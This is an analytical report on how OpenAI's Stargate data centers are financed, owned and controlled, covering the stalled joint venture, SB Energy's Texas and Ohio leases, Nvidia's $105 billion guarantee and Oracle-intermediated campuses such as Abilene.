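In June 2025, five months after the announcement, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, said on an earnings call that Stargate had not formed yet, according to Asianet Newsable. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the venture had not completed any deals and that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about the terms of their partnership. They disagreed partly about how much to build on sites tied to SB Energy, an energy developer that SoftBank backs, according to Shanthi M's *Stargate AI Megaproject Falters?*, which relays the Journal's report. SoftBank would have been on both sides of those deals, so it could have profited from an SB Energy site even if OpenAI preferred a different one.

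The Information published the fullest account in February 2026. It reported that Stargate had no staff, and that people in the data-center industry, including some inside OpenAI, had been joking that the project was less a master plan than a "vibe". The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* summarizes the investigation, whose findings it attributes to three people involved, and says the venture was not developing any data centers. The partners had argued about who was responsible for what and how to structure the venture. Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners* adds that they disagreed about who would own the sites and control the systems in them. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment.

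The lack of staff means little by itself, since OpenAI could have managed the sites for the venture, as Meta does at Hyperion. It matters more that the venture was developing nothing a year after promising to deploy $100 billion immediately. The account relies on anonymous sources, but Catz had said much the same publicly eight months earlier.

A Delaware company called Stargate LLC apparently existed by late January 2025, so Catz probably meant that the partners had not agreed on terms or funded the venture, not that nobody had registered it. There is no public sign that this company has since bought a campus, borrowed money or signed a lease. It may still exist as a shell.

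### OpenAI's attempt to build alone

While the venture was stalled, OpenAI tried to develop its own data centers. Owning them would have made it less dependent on cloud companies, whose prices can exceed the cost of building over the long run. According to The Decoder, lenders were unwilling to put billions of dollars into the projects because OpenAI had heavy losses and an unproven business model. Financial News (2026) also reports that lenders doubted OpenAI could repay its debts.

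OpenAI's finances help explain these doubts. Fortune (2025) reported in November that OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on energy and computing power but expected $20 billion in revenue that year. HSBC calculated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion even if its revenue passed $200 billion by 2030.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* gives a slightly different version, in which OpenAI could not get financing "on competitive terms". This suggests that some lenders might have agreed at a high enough price. Even if a lab can get a loan, the expense alone can lead it to give up ownership.

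Suppose a campus needs an $8 billion loan, and lenders would charge a lab 10% a year but a stronger company 6.5%. The stronger company would pay $280 million less in interest each year. It could borrow the money, build the campus and add $150 million a year to the lab's rent, and the lab would still save $130 million a year. But the lab would be a tenant, and the stronger company, or an SPV it set up, would own the campus, because lenders normally want the borrower to own the property that secures the loan.

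OpenAI made roughly this trade. It had planned to build a campus of about one gigawatt in Texas on its own, put the plan on hold while it negotiated with Oracle, and later brought in SoftBank. After negotiations in Tokyo, OpenAI and SoftBank agreed that SoftBank's side would develop and own the site, in Milam County, and that OpenAI would control its design and sign a long lease. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Oracle likewise borrows the money and leases the capacity, according to Sherwood News.

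### How the company became a brand

OpenAI and its partners changed their descriptions of Stargate as the deals changed. In January 2025 they called it "a new company". In July, when OpenAI agreed with Oracle to develop another 4.5 gigawatts, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* called it "OpenAI's AI infrastructure platform". In September, the companies announced five more US sites. Seetharaman and Wang report that three were with Oracle and two were affiliated with SoftBank, so each site had one main partner instead of the original four.

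By April 2026, the Financial Times had concluded that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI told the newspaper that Stargate was an "umbrella for our compute strategy". One of the newspaper's sources no longer knew what the name meant, according to Exame's *Projeto Stargate, de Trump e big techs, perde força* (2026). OpenAI has also used the name abroad, including for a British project. It paused that project in April because of energy costs and regulation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). A reader can infer from the label "a Stargate site" that OpenAI expects to use the campus's computing power, but not who owns the campus.

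OpenAI also changed how it measured progress. The January announcement promised that one company would invest a sum of money and gave no figure for power. In later statements, OpenAI counts gigawatts under contract, whoever pays for them. By that measure the plan has gone well. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts in the US, a goal it had originally set for 2029, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026).

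Whether Stargate is "ahead of schedule" depends on which schedule one uses and whether one counts signed contracts or working campuses. In September 2025, according to TechInformed, OpenAI described the partners as "on a clear path" to securing all 10 gigawatts by the end of that year. The Decoder reports that OpenAI missed a goal of getting that much from Oracle and SoftBank by then, and made deals with Amazon, Google and the chip companies AMD and Cerebras to cover its needs.

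The joint venture can fairly be called abandoned, but the construction program has grown. Exame reports that OpenAI expected to invest more than $600 billion by the end of the decade. OpenAI mainly gave up its plan to own a large share of what its partners build.

### Credit and who ends up as owner

The companies that could borrow for OpenAI's data centers generally became the owners or the main contract holders. By November 2025, OpenAI's partners were on course to have almost $100 billion of debt linked to the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion of this to invest in OpenAI or help build its data centers. Blue Owl and Crusoe depended on deals with OpenAI to service about $28 billion more of the debt.

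The same article goes too far in describing OpenAI as benefiting from this borrowing without taking on financial risks itself. OpenAI has promised to pay for capacity over many years. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Oracle also share the extra cost if construction runs late or over budget, and both gain if it costs less than planned. OpenAI does not owe the loans, but the payments it owes its partners could still cause it to fail.

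The order of events suggests that OpenAI began leasing data centers out of necessity, since it tried to own them first and turned to leases after lenders refused. Working with partners may well be its policy now. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at Davos in January 2026 that the company does so deliberately to protect its balance sheet. The lenders' refusal was probably not the only cause. SoftBank had its own reason to want the sites, since it was building up SB Energy, and the partners were already quarreling about control in mid-2025.

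Companies with good credit don't always own their campuses, as Meta's sales show. Meta's credit let it choose between owning and renting, which OpenAI could not do in 2025.

A company with good credit can also back a campus through a guarantee, without owning it. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease an Ohio campus that SB Energy is developing (Basil, 2026, *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing*). SB Energy's co-chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, said Nvidia's role "helps us to unlock things like investment-grade financing" (Mint, *SB Energy heads for IPO*). OpenAI's credit was evidently a problem even when the company was only the tenant.

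OpenAI lost less control than the change in equity suggests. It still has a say in how partners design the buildings, now focuses on the hardware inside them, and decides which models to run on the capacity it rents. But weak credit may also make it harder for OpenAI to get capacity at all. A person close to Crusoe told the Financial Times that Microsoft seemed a more reliable tenant than OpenAI, and Microsoft has taken space at Abilene that OpenAI might have used. However, The Information reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had itself declined to expand there, so the evidence from Abilene is mixed.

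## SoftBank's SB Energy as owner, OpenAI as tenant and Nvidia as guarantor

SoftBank owns most of SB Energy, the company that is to own OpenAI's campuses in Milam County, Texas, and Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy has never opened a data center. It began in 2019 as a renewable-energy developer and moved into AI in 2025 by buying a firm that builds and operates data centers, according to Latitude Media (2026). It now has 223 employees and contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of IT capacity, according to Renaissance Capital's investor profile *SB Energy*. OpenAI is the tenant for nearly all of that capacity, and Nvidia has agreed to cover part of the landlord's losses in Ohio if OpenAI stops paying.

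### Milam County, Texas

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it had signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease in Milam County and chosen SB Energy to build and operate the campus. The contract lasts 15 years, according to Mynavi News' *ソフトバンクG、決算で米欧のAIデータセンター開発計画を説明 OpenAIと最長20年契約* (2026), a Japanese report on SoftBank's November results briefing. SoftBank puts the site's IT capacity at 753 megawatts, so the 1.2 gigawatts is probably the power supply for the whole site. The gap between the two figures is wider than at Abilene, which suggests some of the power is spare or meant for a later phase.

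SB Energy supplies the buildings, power equipment and racks (the cabinets that hold servers). Its customers supply the servers and chips, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a machine-generated summary of a company filing.

The partners also agreed to combine OpenAI's data-center design with SB Energy's skills in construction and energy, which fits the reports that OpenAI controls the design. Their partnership is "non-exclusive", so OpenAI can take its design to other developers and SB Energy can build for OpenAI's competitors.

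Control of the design matters most before construction. After that, OpenAI will have less physical control at Milam than Meta has at Hyperion, which Meta manages as well as leases. SB Energy's staff will probably run the power and cooling at Milam, so SB Energy could interrupt OpenAI's servers without first replacing a property manager. Doing so would almost certainly breach the lease.

SoftBank plans to fund such campuses through SPVs with non-recourse loans, so lenders have to rely on OpenAI's rent unless a stronger company offers credit support.

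### How OpenAI came to own part of its landlord

OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy when OpenAI signed the Milam lease. SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which let the holder buy shares at a fixed price and profit if the shares are worth more than that.

The warrants were worth far more than OpenAI's cash investment. SB Energy valued them at $3.6 billion in January and $5.5 billion at the end of June, according to *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank’s Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The Journal describes them as a perk to win OpenAI as a tenant. SB Energy had no finished data centers and needed a well-known customer to attract lenders and investors. Warrants let it reward OpenAI without spending cash.

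The warrants work much like a discount on the rent. SB Energy expects about $430 billion from its data-center contracts, an average of roughly $2.5 million a year per megawatt of IT capacity. At that rate, OpenAI would pay about $28 billion over 15 years at Milam, and the warrants' initial value would equal about an eighth of that. Milam's actual rent is not public, so this is a rough estimate.

After SB Energy's initial public offering (IPO), OpenAI can exercise more of its warrants each time the company's market value passes a set level. OpenAI can help raise that value by renting more space from SB Energy. In August, weeks before SB Energy published its IPO prospectus, OpenAI signed leases in Ohio that would cost about $400 billion at the average rate. The warrants are too small to be the main reason for a commitment of that size, but they give OpenAI an interest in its landlord's share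 price.

That interest has probably lost some value. SB Energy recorded a $1.2 billion loss from revaluing warrants over the first nine months of 2026, although the value of OpenAI's warrants had risen by $1.9 billion in the first six months. If the loss relates only to OpenAI's warrants, they were worth about $4.8 billion by the end of September.

After the IPO, an OpenAI affiliate would hold an indirect stake of more than 5%, according to Teleborsa's *SB Energy presenta domanda di IPO negli USA* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The Journal expects the stake to stay below 10%. A stake that small would not give OpenAI control of SB Energy, and it would be in the parent company, not in the SPVs that would own the campuses. Meta, by contrast, owns 20% of the venture that holds Hyperion and may have vetoes over its decisions.

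Mint reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also an early personal investor in SB Energy. If he still has shares, he has a personal interest in the leases OpenAI signs with the company.

### The Ohio campus and its land

Nvidia (2026) announced the terms for the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in August. SB Energy will build, own and operate it, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. The planned IT capacity is 8 gigawatts, more than ten times Milam's, and the first part should open in 2028. SB Energy had not started building by September.

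OpenAI signed 17 leases averaging about 470 megawatts each. It had signed the Milam lease seven months earlier, although *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) calls the Ohio campus the first that OpenAI has leased directly.

Sources differ on who owns the campus's land. Latitude Media reports that the campus is on federal land, while Nvidia's announcement describes a mix of private and federal land that includes the decommissioned Portsmouth uranium-enrichment plant. A notice on the Permitting Dashboard, a federal website that tracks environmental reviews, links the data center's review to a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers. Developers can need such a permit on private land too, so the notice does not show who owns the land under the buildings.

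SB Energy told investors that it "will own and operate the data center site", according to Latitude Media. This suggests that the buildings will stand mostly on private land, though SB Energy could also own buildings on land it leases from the government. Either way, OpenAI's direct landlord will be SB Energy, not the US government. The companies do not appear to have published how many acres are federal.

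The government may still have a lot of influence over the campus through the electricity supply. Latitude Media reports that the US government will own the gas plant next to the campus. A different SoftBank affiliate is developing the plant, and SB Energy does not expect to own or operate it. The plant is to have a capacity of 9.2 gigawatts and cost $33 billion, with construction due to start in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*. SoftBank attributes the loss in that headline to other projects, not to PORTS-Pike.

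The campus could hardly run at full scale without the gas plant, because the regional grid is short of capacity. In September SB Energy reported that the plant still had no financing or construction contracts and needed permits.

### What Nvidia has guaranteed

Nvidia's guarantee covers the leases on the first 4.25 gigawatts, up to a total of $105 billion. Mint describes this amount as financing for the campus, but Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee unless OpenAI fails to pay. Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, summarizes the terms from Nvidia's regulatory filing:

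1. The guarantee on each lease takes effect when the lease begins, provided that the building is ready for service and meets other conditions.
2. Nvidia's obligation arises if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or otherwise fails to make required payments.
3. Nvidia can take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end.
4. Nvidia generally pays the difference if a new tenant or buyer brings in less than the lease's guaranteed minimum value.
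5. OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia.

Suppose the minimum for one lease is $6 billion and SB Energy recovers $4.5 billion from a new tenant. Nvidia pays the other $1.5 billion and can claim it from OpenAI. That claim would be useful if OpenAI had missed a payment while temporarily short of cash, but an insolvent OpenAI could probably repay only part of it.

Meta's guarantee at Hyperion is also a residual value guarantee (RVG), but it covers Meta's own decision to leave, while Nvidia's covers OpenAI's failure to pay. Nvidia's is therefore closer to a rent guarantee, with the added right to take over the leased space.

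The $105 billion cap is high relative to the cost of the buildings. It equals about $25 million per megawatt of IT capacity, while SB Energy expects to spend just under $20 million per megawatt across all its data centers, or about $173 billion in total. The cap also equals about ten years of rent at SB Energy's average rate. A building's lenders should therefore be fairly safe once it opens, as long as Nvidia can pay.

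Lenders are less protected during construction. The guarantee begins only when a building is ready, so it would not cover a campus that SB Energy failed to finish. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expects the first guarantees to take effect in the company's fiscal 2029, roughly calendar 2028, according to Jon Peddie Research. Until then, lenders are relying on SB Energy, which has not yet completed a data center.

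Like Meta's guarantee, Nvidia's would probably cost the most during an AI slump, when Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips. Nvidia's earlier guarantees of data-center leases totaled at most $3.5 billion, one-thirtieth of its commitment in Ohio.

Nvidia had discussed a much larger guarantee. Lilly reports that Nvidia's share price fell 5% after news of a proposed $250 billion commitment, and suggests that investors' objections led the company to cover only 4.25 gigawatts at first. Nvidia can back the remaining 3.78 gigawatts later. If it doesn't, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's account of the prospectus.

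At the same amount per megawatt, the second guarantee would be about $93 billion, which few companies could credibly offer. A cloud company might want some of the space in return, and a rival chipmaker might want OpenAI to install its chips. The published terms do not cover what happens to the leases if OpenAI cannot find a guarantor. Without one, SB Energy would probably struggle to fund that half of the campus, so OpenAI's 8-gigawatt contract is much less certain than the headline figure implies.

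Nvidia's obligations can last up to 20 years from the start of each lease. They end early if OpenAI terminates a lease under its terms or obtains a satisfactory credit rating, which could allow it to support the leases by itself, as it could not in 2026.

### Who supplies and owns the chips

In return for its guarantee, Nvidia will be the exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment. OpenAI has to use Nvidia's chips and networking in the first 4.25 gigawatts, "subject to limited exceptions" that Nvidia has not described. The August announcement applies the exclusivity to all of PORTS-Pike, but that seems likely to change for the other half if a competing chipmaker becomes the guarantor there.

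Nvidia's exclusivity takes an important part of operational control away from the tenant. OpenAI now has its own chip, Jalapeno, designed with Broadcom for answering users' queries. Even if Jalapeno became much cheaper to run than Nvidia's chips by 2030, OpenAI could not freely install it in the first half of the campus. The exclusivity does not appear to give Nvidia any say over which models OpenAI trains or serves on the equipment.

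OpenAI has discussed installing about 300 megawatts of Jalapeno chips in another data center that it will lease from SB Energy, according to CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*, a Reuters summary of a report in The Information. The article does not name the site, but Milam is the most likely because it is already under construction and has no known exclusivity agreement with Nvidia. At Milam, the chips would take up about 40% of the IT capacity.

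SB Energy will not own the chips at either campus because its customers must provide them, but OpenAI may not own them either. Lilly reports separate talks between Nvidia and OpenAI about financing chip purchases that could reach $350 billion over the life of the Ohio project, about twice what SB Energy expects to spend on all its data centers. OpenAI could borrow to buy the chips and own them subject to the lenders' claims, or a separate vehicle could buy them and rent them to OpenAI, which would then rent its chips and its buildings from different owners. Neither Nvidia nor OpenAI has announced which arrangement they will use.

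### What the prospectus shows about votes and leases

SB Energy published its prospectus at the start of September 2026. The main investors also have other roles at its campuses:

| Investor | Stake in SB Energy | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Majority owner; expects to keep control after the IPO | Developer of the Ohio gas plant, through an affiliate; investor in OpenAI |
| OpenAI | More than 5% after the IPO, plus unvested warrants | Tenant in Milam County and Ohio |
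| Nvidia | $3 billion commitment for Class N shares | Guarantor and exclusive chip supplier in Ohio |
| Ares Management, an investment firm | $800 million of preferred shares | None announced |

Nvidia's Class N shares have no votes, according to W.Media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026). A small block of votes would probably give Nvidia little extra influence, because SoftBank controls SB Energy and Nvidia's contracts already let it choose the hardware for much of the Ohio campus and decide what happens to the lease if OpenAI defaults.

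SoftBank has interests on both sides of the leases. As SB Energy's majority owner, it benefits from high rent and strict enforcement, but as a large investor in OpenAI, it loses if the rent ruins OpenAI. SB Energy's other shareholders don't have that reason to be lenient, so if OpenAI asked for a rent reduction in 2030, they might want to refuse while SoftBank preferred to agree. Nasdaq, where SB Energy plans to list, generally lets companies with a controlling shareholder operate without a majority of independent directors, though SB Energy may choose to have one.

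The lease terms are less clear. Nvidia's guarantee ends if OpenAI properly terminates a lease, which implies that OpenAI has some right to leave before the 20 years are up. That right is probably narrow, covering events such as very late delivery or the destruction of a building. Lenders would be unlikely to fund the campus if OpenAI could leave whenever it liked, because its departure would end both the rent and the guarantee.

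Nvidia's right to take over a lease also means that SB Energy has agreed in advance to at least one possible replacement tenant. Published accounts of the prospectus do not describe OpenAI's right to assign its leases or sublet. SB Energy would have good reason to restrict both, because it has planned its financing around OpenAI's tenancy and Nvidia's guarantee.

SB Energy told investors that it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI as a tenant and shareholder. About 99% of its $430 billion in expected rent should come from OpenAI, since SoftBank's lease of a small site in Austin accounts for about $2.5 billion (Haaland, 2026, *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*). SB Energy also warned that its ability to fund the Ohio campus depends significantly on Nvidia's guarantee.

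This dependence gives OpenAI some protection as a tenant. Unlike a landlord with many tenants, SB Energy would lose almost all its expected data-center income if OpenAI left. It would have to be very confident of finding a replacement before evicting OpenAI over a missed payment.

### Why SB Energy has not gone public

SB Energy hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion in an IPO as early as September 2026. It amended its prospectus on September 21, but by late October it was considering waiting until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Investors had become less interested in data-center companies, and yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds had jumped. Another AI cloud company, Firmus, had withdrawn its IPO, according to 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026). Investors were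 also cool toward a $60 billion valuation for SB Energy, according to that article's headline.

SB Energy updated its filing on November 19 with results through September, so it was still pursuing the offering. It does not appear to have set a price or sold shares to the public by early December.

The delay holds back part of Nvidia's investment. Nvidia committed $1.5 billion to buy shares at the IPO price, which it cannot do until the IPO happens. It committed another $1.5 billion through a prepaid forward, a contract in which the buyer pays first and receives shares later. This is probably the $1.5 billion that Nvidia said in August it would invest "now". OpenAI also has to wait, because the market-value targets for its remaining warrants apply only after the listing.

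Even a successful IPO would cover only 3% to 4% of SB Energy's planned spending on data centers. The company had about $1 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of September and $1.2 billion of debt due within a year, so nearly all the construction money has to come from new loans and other investors.

Loans without a strong guarantor look very expensive. CNA reports that lenders discussed interest rates in the high teens for the data center where OpenAI may install Jalapeno, though the rate was not final and Reuters could not verify the report. If SB Energy borrowed 80% of its average construction cost at 17%, it would owe about $2.7 million a year in interest per megawatt, more than the $2.5 million it expects in rent. It could afford such a loan briefly during construction, but not for 20 years. This helps explain why SB Energy gave up the choice of chips in Ohio for Nvidia's guarantee.

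### Who could decide, delay or block use of the Ohio campus

| Party | What it can decide | How it could delay or block use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Which models to train or serve; when to install equipment, within the lease terms | Leave space empty while paying rent; fail to find a second guarantor |
| SB Energy, under SoftBank's control | The pace of construction; how to run the buildings, power and cooling | Finish late; cut off power or access, probably in breach of the lease |
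| Nvidia | Which chips go into the first 4.25 gigawatts; whether to back the rest | Deliver chips late; decline the second guarantee |
| Lenders | Whether to fund construction, and at what price | Refuse to lend |
| US government | Whether to grant permits; how to run the gas plant, if it owns it | Refuse or delay a permit; delay or interrupt the power supply |

Before the campus opens, the lenders and whoever delivers the gas plant have the most power to stop it. The government could also delay construction through the environmental review for the Army Corps permit, which SB Energy applied for in May.

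Once a building is open and OpenAI is paying, OpenAI alone should decide what to compute there. SB Energy could interrupt the work most directly, because it would run the building. SoftBank could presumably order an interruption through its control of SB Energy, but that would harm OpenAI, in which it has invested heavily, and risk SB Energy's main source of income.

A default by OpenAI would change this most. Nvidia could take over the leases on 4.25 gigawatts and offer the space to another AI developer, which would then choose the models. Nvidia might have to wait, because US bankruptcy law generally prevents a landlord from immediately evicting an insolvent tenant and gives the tenant time to decide whether to keep its lease. If OpenAI could pay its rent and make up missed payments, it might keep the buildings and continue training during the bankruptcy.

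## Campuses where Oracle stands between the owner and OpenAI

OpenAI signed the leases itself in Milam County and Ohio, but at Abilene and several newer campuses, Oracle rents the buildings from the developer's vehicle that owns them. Oracle installs the chips, runs the machines and sells the computing power to OpenAI as a cloud service. Its role is roughly that of the cloud company at Larch Creek, the invented campus, except that Oracle probably owns most of its chips instead of renting them.

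OpenAI accepted Oracle as an intermediary between itself and the campus owners mainly because Oracle's stronger credit made the campuses cheaper to finance, according to Wallstreetcn's *A year after the White House press conference* (2026), which retells The Information's investigation of Stargate.

### The venture that owns Abilene

In October 2024, three months before Stargate was announced at the White House, the developer Crusoe formed a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data-center investment firm, for two buildings in Abilene. Crusoe (2024) called the deal a "forward takeout", in which investors commit to a building before the developer has finished it. Blue Owl's funds and Primary sponsored the two buildings, while Crusoe was to design, build and operate them.

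In May 2025 the partners announced six more buildings and put the venture's total size at $15 billion. This time Crusoe (2025) listed itself among the sponsors, so it may own a larger share of the later buildings than of the first two. The partners have not published their shares. Blue Owl's funds probably supplied most of the equity, since Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, said a project this large would not have been possible without the outside investors.

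JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first two buildings, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). It then led a group of lenders that provided $7.1 billion for the other six, according to both CoStar and CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. The two loans cover 63% of the $15 billion. Construction loans usually last only a few years, so the venture will probably have to replace them with long-term debt, and any new lender will look mainly at Oracle's lease.

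Some published figures for the campus are easy to misread. The 206 megawatts in the first announcement matches Epoch AI's estimate of IT capacity for the first two buildings, but the 1.2 gigawatts given for all eight seems to be the total power supply. If the other six buildings are like the first two, the whole campus has about 820 megawatts of IT capacity. Crusoe also wrote that each building can hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's "GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, so Crusoe must have meant up to 50,000 chips per building, or 400,000 across the campus. That agrees with its earlier figure of 100,000 chips for two buildings.

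### Oracle's lease and the chips

The partners at first described their tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale" company with a long-term lease on all the space. CommercialSearch, citing Data Center Dynamics, identifies the tenant as Oracle and reports that it leases the entire campus. The rent and the length of the lease do not appear to be public.

The venture almost certainly did not buy the chips. Epoch AI estimates the computing equipment in the first two buildings at $5.4 billion, and the venture had only $3.4 billion to spend on those buildings. Oracle is the most likely buyer and owner, because OpenAI reported in July 2025 that Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia's chips in June. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) lists Oracle as the chip owner at another campus intended for OpenAI.

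OpenAI may still have paid for some of the hardware in advance. In its results for the year to May 2026, Oracle reported $75 billion of hardware that customers had prepaid for or supplied themselves under its large AI contracts. It did not say how much of this involved OpenAI, or whether any of it was at Abilene. The distinction affects control, because a customer that prepays has a claim to a service while Oracle can still own the machines, whereas a customer that supplies its own chips would normally remain their owner and could ask for them back if the relationship broke down.

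OpenAI decides what to run on the Abilene machines. It was using them for early training and inference jobs by July 2025, and later to train GPT-6 Astra, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Neither OpenAI nor Oracle has described any limit on which models OpenAI may train or serve. Oracle (2025) confirmed in a fact sheet that the campus runs on its cloud service, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, so OpenAI uses systems that Oracle manages.

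### The 4.5-gigawatt agreement

Abilene became the model for a much larger contract. In spring 2025 OpenAI's Stargate team met Oracle executives, including Clay Magouyrk, then head of Oracle's cloud business and now one of its two chief executives. They settled on a single agreement covering many campuses, which would spread the risk better than signing for one campus at a time. Oracle then took over sites OpenAI had been considering for its own campuses, including one the developer Vantage Data Centers was planning in Wisconsin, according to Wallstreetcn.

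The companies announced the agreement in July 2025. It covers up to 4.5 gigawatts in the United States, on top of Abilene, and is worth more than $300 billion, according to a joint statement published by SoftBank (2025). OpenAI expected the new sites and Abilene together to run more than two million chips.

Oracle and OpenAI reportedly share cost overruns and savings. If they split them equally and Oracle expected to spend $10 billion on a campus, OpenAI would pay an extra $500 million if Oracle spent $11 billion and gain $500 million if it spent $9 billion. The actual split and the list of costs that count are not public. The Decoder and Wallstreetcn both take the story from The Information, so their accounts do not confirm each other.

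If the report is right, OpenAI would pay for delays at campuses where other companies choose the contractors, a risk that cloud customers rarely take. Meta's position at Hyperion is harsher, since it reportedly pays the whole overrun above 105% of the budget, but Meta also manages the construction. Without that control, OpenAI would have good reason to ask for a say in the design and schedule. Wallstreetcn reports that some of OpenAI's infrastructure agreements give it special rights over design, but doesn't specify whether the Oracle agreement is one of them.

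Oracle has to pay for its part long before OpenAI's payments cover the cost. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in the year to May 2026, and at the end of that year it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026. But in November it announced another $20 billion of financing, about half of it debt. Oracle then said the OpenAI contract was fully funded, though it counted vendor financing (credit from its suppliers) as part of the funding.

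### Shackelford County and Saline Township

Vantage is building its Frontier campus in Shackelford County, Texas, near Abilene. w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025) describes a plan for ten buildings totaling 1.4 gigawatts on about 1,200 acres. Capital Brief, citing Bloomberg, reported that JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG were leading a $22 billion loan for the $25 billion project, and that the investment firms Silver Lake and DigitalBridge had committed $3 billion of equity.

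Related Digital, the data-center arm of the property developer Related Companies, is building the other campus in Saline Township, Michigan. It formed a joint venture with Blackstone's funds, and the $16 billion transaction closed on April 30, 2026, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that advised Related Digital. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) also worked on the transaction. The campus will have three buildings and more than one gigawatt of capacity, and Related Digital is developing it for Oracle as part of Oracle's partnership with OpenAI.

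| | Abilene | Shackelford County | Saline Township |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl's funds and Primary | Vantage, with equity from Silver Lake and DigitalBridge | Venture of Related Digital and Blackstone's funds |
| Cost | $15 billion | $25 billion | $16 billion |
| Debt | $9.4 billion of construction loans | $22 billion loan | about $14 billion, long-term and fixed-rate |
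| Main lenders | JPMorgan and others | JPMorgan, MUFG and others | PIMCO and others |
| Tenant | Oracle | Oracle, very probably | Oracle |
| User | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Oracle's tenancy is a little less certain in Shackelford County than at the other two sites. Oracle and OpenAI announced the site together, and Oracle describes it as its next gigawatt-scale campus, but Vantage and Oracle do not seem to have published the lease. In November 2026, Oracle said it was on track to hand over racks of Nvidia's newest chips there within weeks.

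The owners of the two later campuses are putting in much less of their own money. Debt covers about 88% of the cost at both, compared with 63% at Abilene. If the Saline campus lost an eighth of its value, the owners' equity would be gone, and the lenders would bear any further loss. Lenders accept this because they rely more on Oracle's rent than on the resale value of a building in rural Texas or Michigan.

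Saline and Abilene also have different types of debt. The Saline venture sold long-term, fixed-rate bonds before most of the construction, so it does not need to refinance when the buildings open. If interest rates rise, or if lenders lose confidence in Oracle, Abilene's owners might have to pay more for their next loan, while Saline's would be protected. PIMCO, also the main lender at Hyperion, bought about $10 billion of the Saline bonds, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters.

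Saline also shows that a change of equity investor can matter little to the user. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* reports that negotiations with investors lasted for months and put the project in doubt. Blue Owl withdrew in late 2025 and Blackstone took its place, according to CRE Daily's newsletter item *Data Centers Score a $16B Record-Breaking Win for Michigan*, which does not give Blue Owl's reasons. Oracle remained the tenant and OpenAI the intended user. If no one had replaced Blue Owl, though, OpenAI could have lost a gigawatt of planned capacity because of a decision that neither it nor Oracle made.

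### How the Abilene expansion went to Microsoft

In mid-2025, Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI began discussing an expansion of Abilene from about 1.2 gigawatts to about 2 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware. In September 2025, Oracle described the addition as a "potential" 600 megawatts, which roughly matches the increase of about 800 megawatts if Oracle was counting only IT capacity.

In early 2026 OpenAI declined the extra space. Oracle still planned to take it for a different AI customer but changed its mind around the start of March, according to The Information. Nvidia then helped arrange talks between Crusoe and Meta, which considered leasing the site. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that the original plan collapsed because of long financing negotiations and OpenAI's changing needs.

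On March 27, Crusoe announced that it would build two more buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant for Microsoft next to the Oracle campus. Earlier that month, Sachin Katti, who leads OpenAI's computing infrastructure, said that OpenAI had considered expanding at Abilene but chose to put the capacity elsewhere, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026).

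On March 9, Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect" and said that it and Crusoe were working "in lockstep". It added that it had completed leasing for the 4.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware points out that Oracle did not say whether it had dropped the expansion. All of its statements could be true even if it had, because the 4.5 gigawatts are at other sites.

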